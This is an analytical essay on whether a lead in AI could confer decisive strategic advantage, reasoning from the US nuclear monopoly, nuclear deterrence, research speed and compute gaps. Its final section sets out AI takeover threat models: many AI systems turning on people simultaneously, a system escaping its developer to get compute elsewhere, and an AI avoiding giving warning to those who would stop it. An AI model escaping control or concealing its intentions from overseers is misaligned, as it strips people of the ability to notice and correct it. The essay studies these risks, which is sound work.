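The advantage a side gets from thirty years of technological progress depends on its opponent. In Biddle's simulations of 73 Easting, American forces with the same equipment suffered far higher losses against careful defenders than against careless ones. This suggests that a year's lead in AI could be overwhelming against a state that had left its power grid and military networks poorly protected, but much less useful against one that had prepared.

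The inference has limits because Biddle's careful defenders could protect themselves by digging in. Some weapons, most obviously the atomic bomb, leave the other side with no comparable defense.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Their explosive energy per unit of weight was thousands of years ahead of the previous trend, and cities can't hide or spread out the way a platoon can. The United States still did not come to dominate the world, which suggests that a jump in technology is not enough for world domination.

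Contributors to the discussion of KatjaGrace's post disagreed about whether the United States could have used its early nuclear weapons to dominate the world. One thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. It also had a strong air force and air defences to use against American bombers, and it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

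The other possibility is that the Americans could have done it but chose not to. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, names the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell as supporters of a preventive nuclear war. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear weapons and no country could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules. The plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the United States and its friends could easily outvote him.

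We can't test which explanation is right, and they have very different implications for AI. If the Americans lacked the means to exploit their lead, even a huge technical lead in AI may not be decisive. If they lacked only the will, the world was safe because of who had the lead, and a more ruthless or less cautious holder might have used it.

In either case the opportunity closed in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The bomb gave it a way to retaliate, though not a way to shield its cities. The episode suggests that the length of a lead matters less than whether the other side can get a countermeasure ready before the leader acts. The Soviet countermeasure took four years, and the United States did not use its advantage in that time.

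### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are now a countermeasure to a rival's other advantages. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He thinks a nuclear state would remain quite secure even against a rival with far better AI. To escape retaliation, the rival would have to destroy every weapon in a first strike or stop nearly all of those that survived.

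Fearon considers several possible threats and how a country could respond. If AI could break into the networks that control a country's nuclear weapons, the country could disconnect them from outside networks. If AI made missile defence nearly perfect, the country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs. If AI could detect all the smuggling too, Fearon writes, "That would really be something."

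He also doubts that anyone could trust a plan for a perfect first strike. It would involve thousands of steps, from finding submarines to hitting mobile launchers, and nobody could rehearse all of them together. If a plan has 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only about 37 percent. Better AI could make each step more reliable, but the attacker would still have to trust its estimate of that reliability. The defender can make that estimate less accurate by using decoys, or by choosing its moves with a coin flip, which no intelligence can predict without seeing the coin.

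This is a strong argument about one nuclear power invading another, but it doesn't apply to states that have neither nuclear weapons nor dependable allies. Fearon also admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail leaders, an extreme version of the political route that worries Kokotajlo. And his reasoning may not reassure governments. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, warns that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so the fear of a disarming strike could provoke a war even if such a strike were impossible.

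### Research speed and countermeasure speed

A countermeasure that takes four years may be far too slow if research speeds up, even if it would have been quick enough at the old pace. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one entered service, detection technology would be 50 years ahead of what anyone now expects by the time that submarine retires.

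No shipyard could keep up with that. But the submarines are there to make retaliation certain, and there are other ways to do this. Fearon mentions bombers kept in the air, missiles on trucks and weapons hidden on the seabed. Russia has developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A state that relied only on submarines would be in serious trouble, but one that could quickly move some of its weapons elsewhere might lose little.

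The side that leads in AI still has to build what it designs. Fearon notes that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and a military that can use the result. If both sides have to wait for factories, faster research may change the balance less than it first appears. The dangerous case is an advantage that the leader can use immediately through software but the other side can counter only by building something.

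A rival also can't start on a countermeasure to something it doesn't know about. Pruet and colleagues think AI could make secrets easier to keep, because discoveries made inside a data centre may be almost invisible from outside, but also harder to keep, because a rival's AI might make the same discovery independently. British intelligence invented public key cryptography, a way of exchanging coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and hid it for years, until outside researchers published the idea. With capable AI on both sides, such a secret could last a much shorter time.

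### Are the followers catching up?

In late 2026 the best models that anyone could download and run were some months behind the strongest public ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A capability that only the richest companies can afford this year may therefore be within reach of many others next year.

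The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The Chinese site has about a fourteenth of Colossus 2's capacity. If costs fall 13-fold a year, then about a year from now the site could do what Colossus 2 can do today, provided the savings reached it in full. But Colossus 2 would benefit from the same savings, so it could still do about fourteen times as much as the Chinese site.

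Whether it matters more that the lead is one year or that it is fourteenfold depends on what the AI is for. If a state needs AI that can find vulnerabilities in its own networks, getting it a year late may be tolerable, provided nobody attacks in the meantime. But if two states are racing to make discoveries, and having fourteen times as many AI researchers lets one get much further, the other may never catch up.

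The calculation is crude because it compares two sites rather than two countries, and it applies a figure for the cost of running AI to computers that companies also need for training it. A government also may not be able to use all the capacity its country has on paper. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a state would take to redirect its computers to a national purpose in an emergency, since a country with many scattered data centres might take longer than one whose smaller stock already served its military.

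Comparing public models also understates the lead, because the top companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Some of the methods that make AI cheaper are also secret, so followers benefit only if they rediscover or steal them. The evidence from 2026 therefore shows more clearly that followers can reproduce last year's AI than how far behind they are today. It gives little reason to think any company already has a decisive advantage, but a lead of a few months would be more concerning if research became much faster inside one company than outside it.

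### An AI that acts for itself

The leading side discussed so far is a state or a company, which must decide to use its AI and learn how. An AI system that acted against its developers' wishes would not need anyone to adopt it for that purpose. Fearon says he has no considered view on this possibility, and Biddle's theory doesn't cover it.

Bostrom thought an AI would be more likely than a government to use a decisive advantage. In Dialogue Review's summary, states rarely bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, while an AI might. States also contain factions that can split or betray the leadership, and their leaders care about the harm a war would do to people. An AI might be a single agent with neither concern.

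These are reasons to doubt that restraint like America's in the 1940s would protect anyone again, but they depend on assumptions about the AI's goals. An AI with something to lose could be as cautious as a government. Copies of the same model can also behave differently. In Vaid's experiments, whether agents running the same model cheated depended heavily on what they had seen their teammates do, so in a conspiracy of thousands of copies, some could refuse to take part or report the others.

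Christiano described a different obstacle in a 2014 comment. He expected AI to be better suited to productive work than to war, which takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought a sophisticated AI might do fairly well against a completely unprepared world, but said he would be surprised if it were still so unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

An AI might not need an army of its own, though. Other readers in the same discussion pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, relying on local allies and on diseases to which the Spaniards were immune. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was following the AI's advice. By 2021 he thought the most plausible scenario was that many powerful AI systems, already at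 work throughout society, would turn on the people in charge at the same time.

Friction in adopting AI would limit that scenario considerably. The AI systems could seize only the positions that companies and governments had already given them, so every ministry that adopted AI slowly, or kept people in control of its payments and weapons, would leave them less to seize. In this scenario, slow adoption makes people safer directly rather than by smoothing out a trend.

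It offers less protection against a system that escapes from its developer and gets computing power elsewhere. Such a system would need no procurement office, training programme or permission to fire. It would still need electricity and chips, and people or robots to do physical work. Its plans could fail for the reasons Fearon gives for doubting a perfect first strike, since it too would have incomplete information and only one attempt. But it could do terrible harm without achieving domination. Fearon's main worry about AI is that it will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and an AI acting alone might also be able to make them.

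People could counter an escaped AI by cutting off its computers and money and disconnecting whatever it might attack, but only after they noticed it. The Soviet Union had warning of the American bomb from its spies in the programme, and in August 1945 the world learned that the bomb worked. An AI that expected people to stop it would have good reason to avoid giving them a similar warning.
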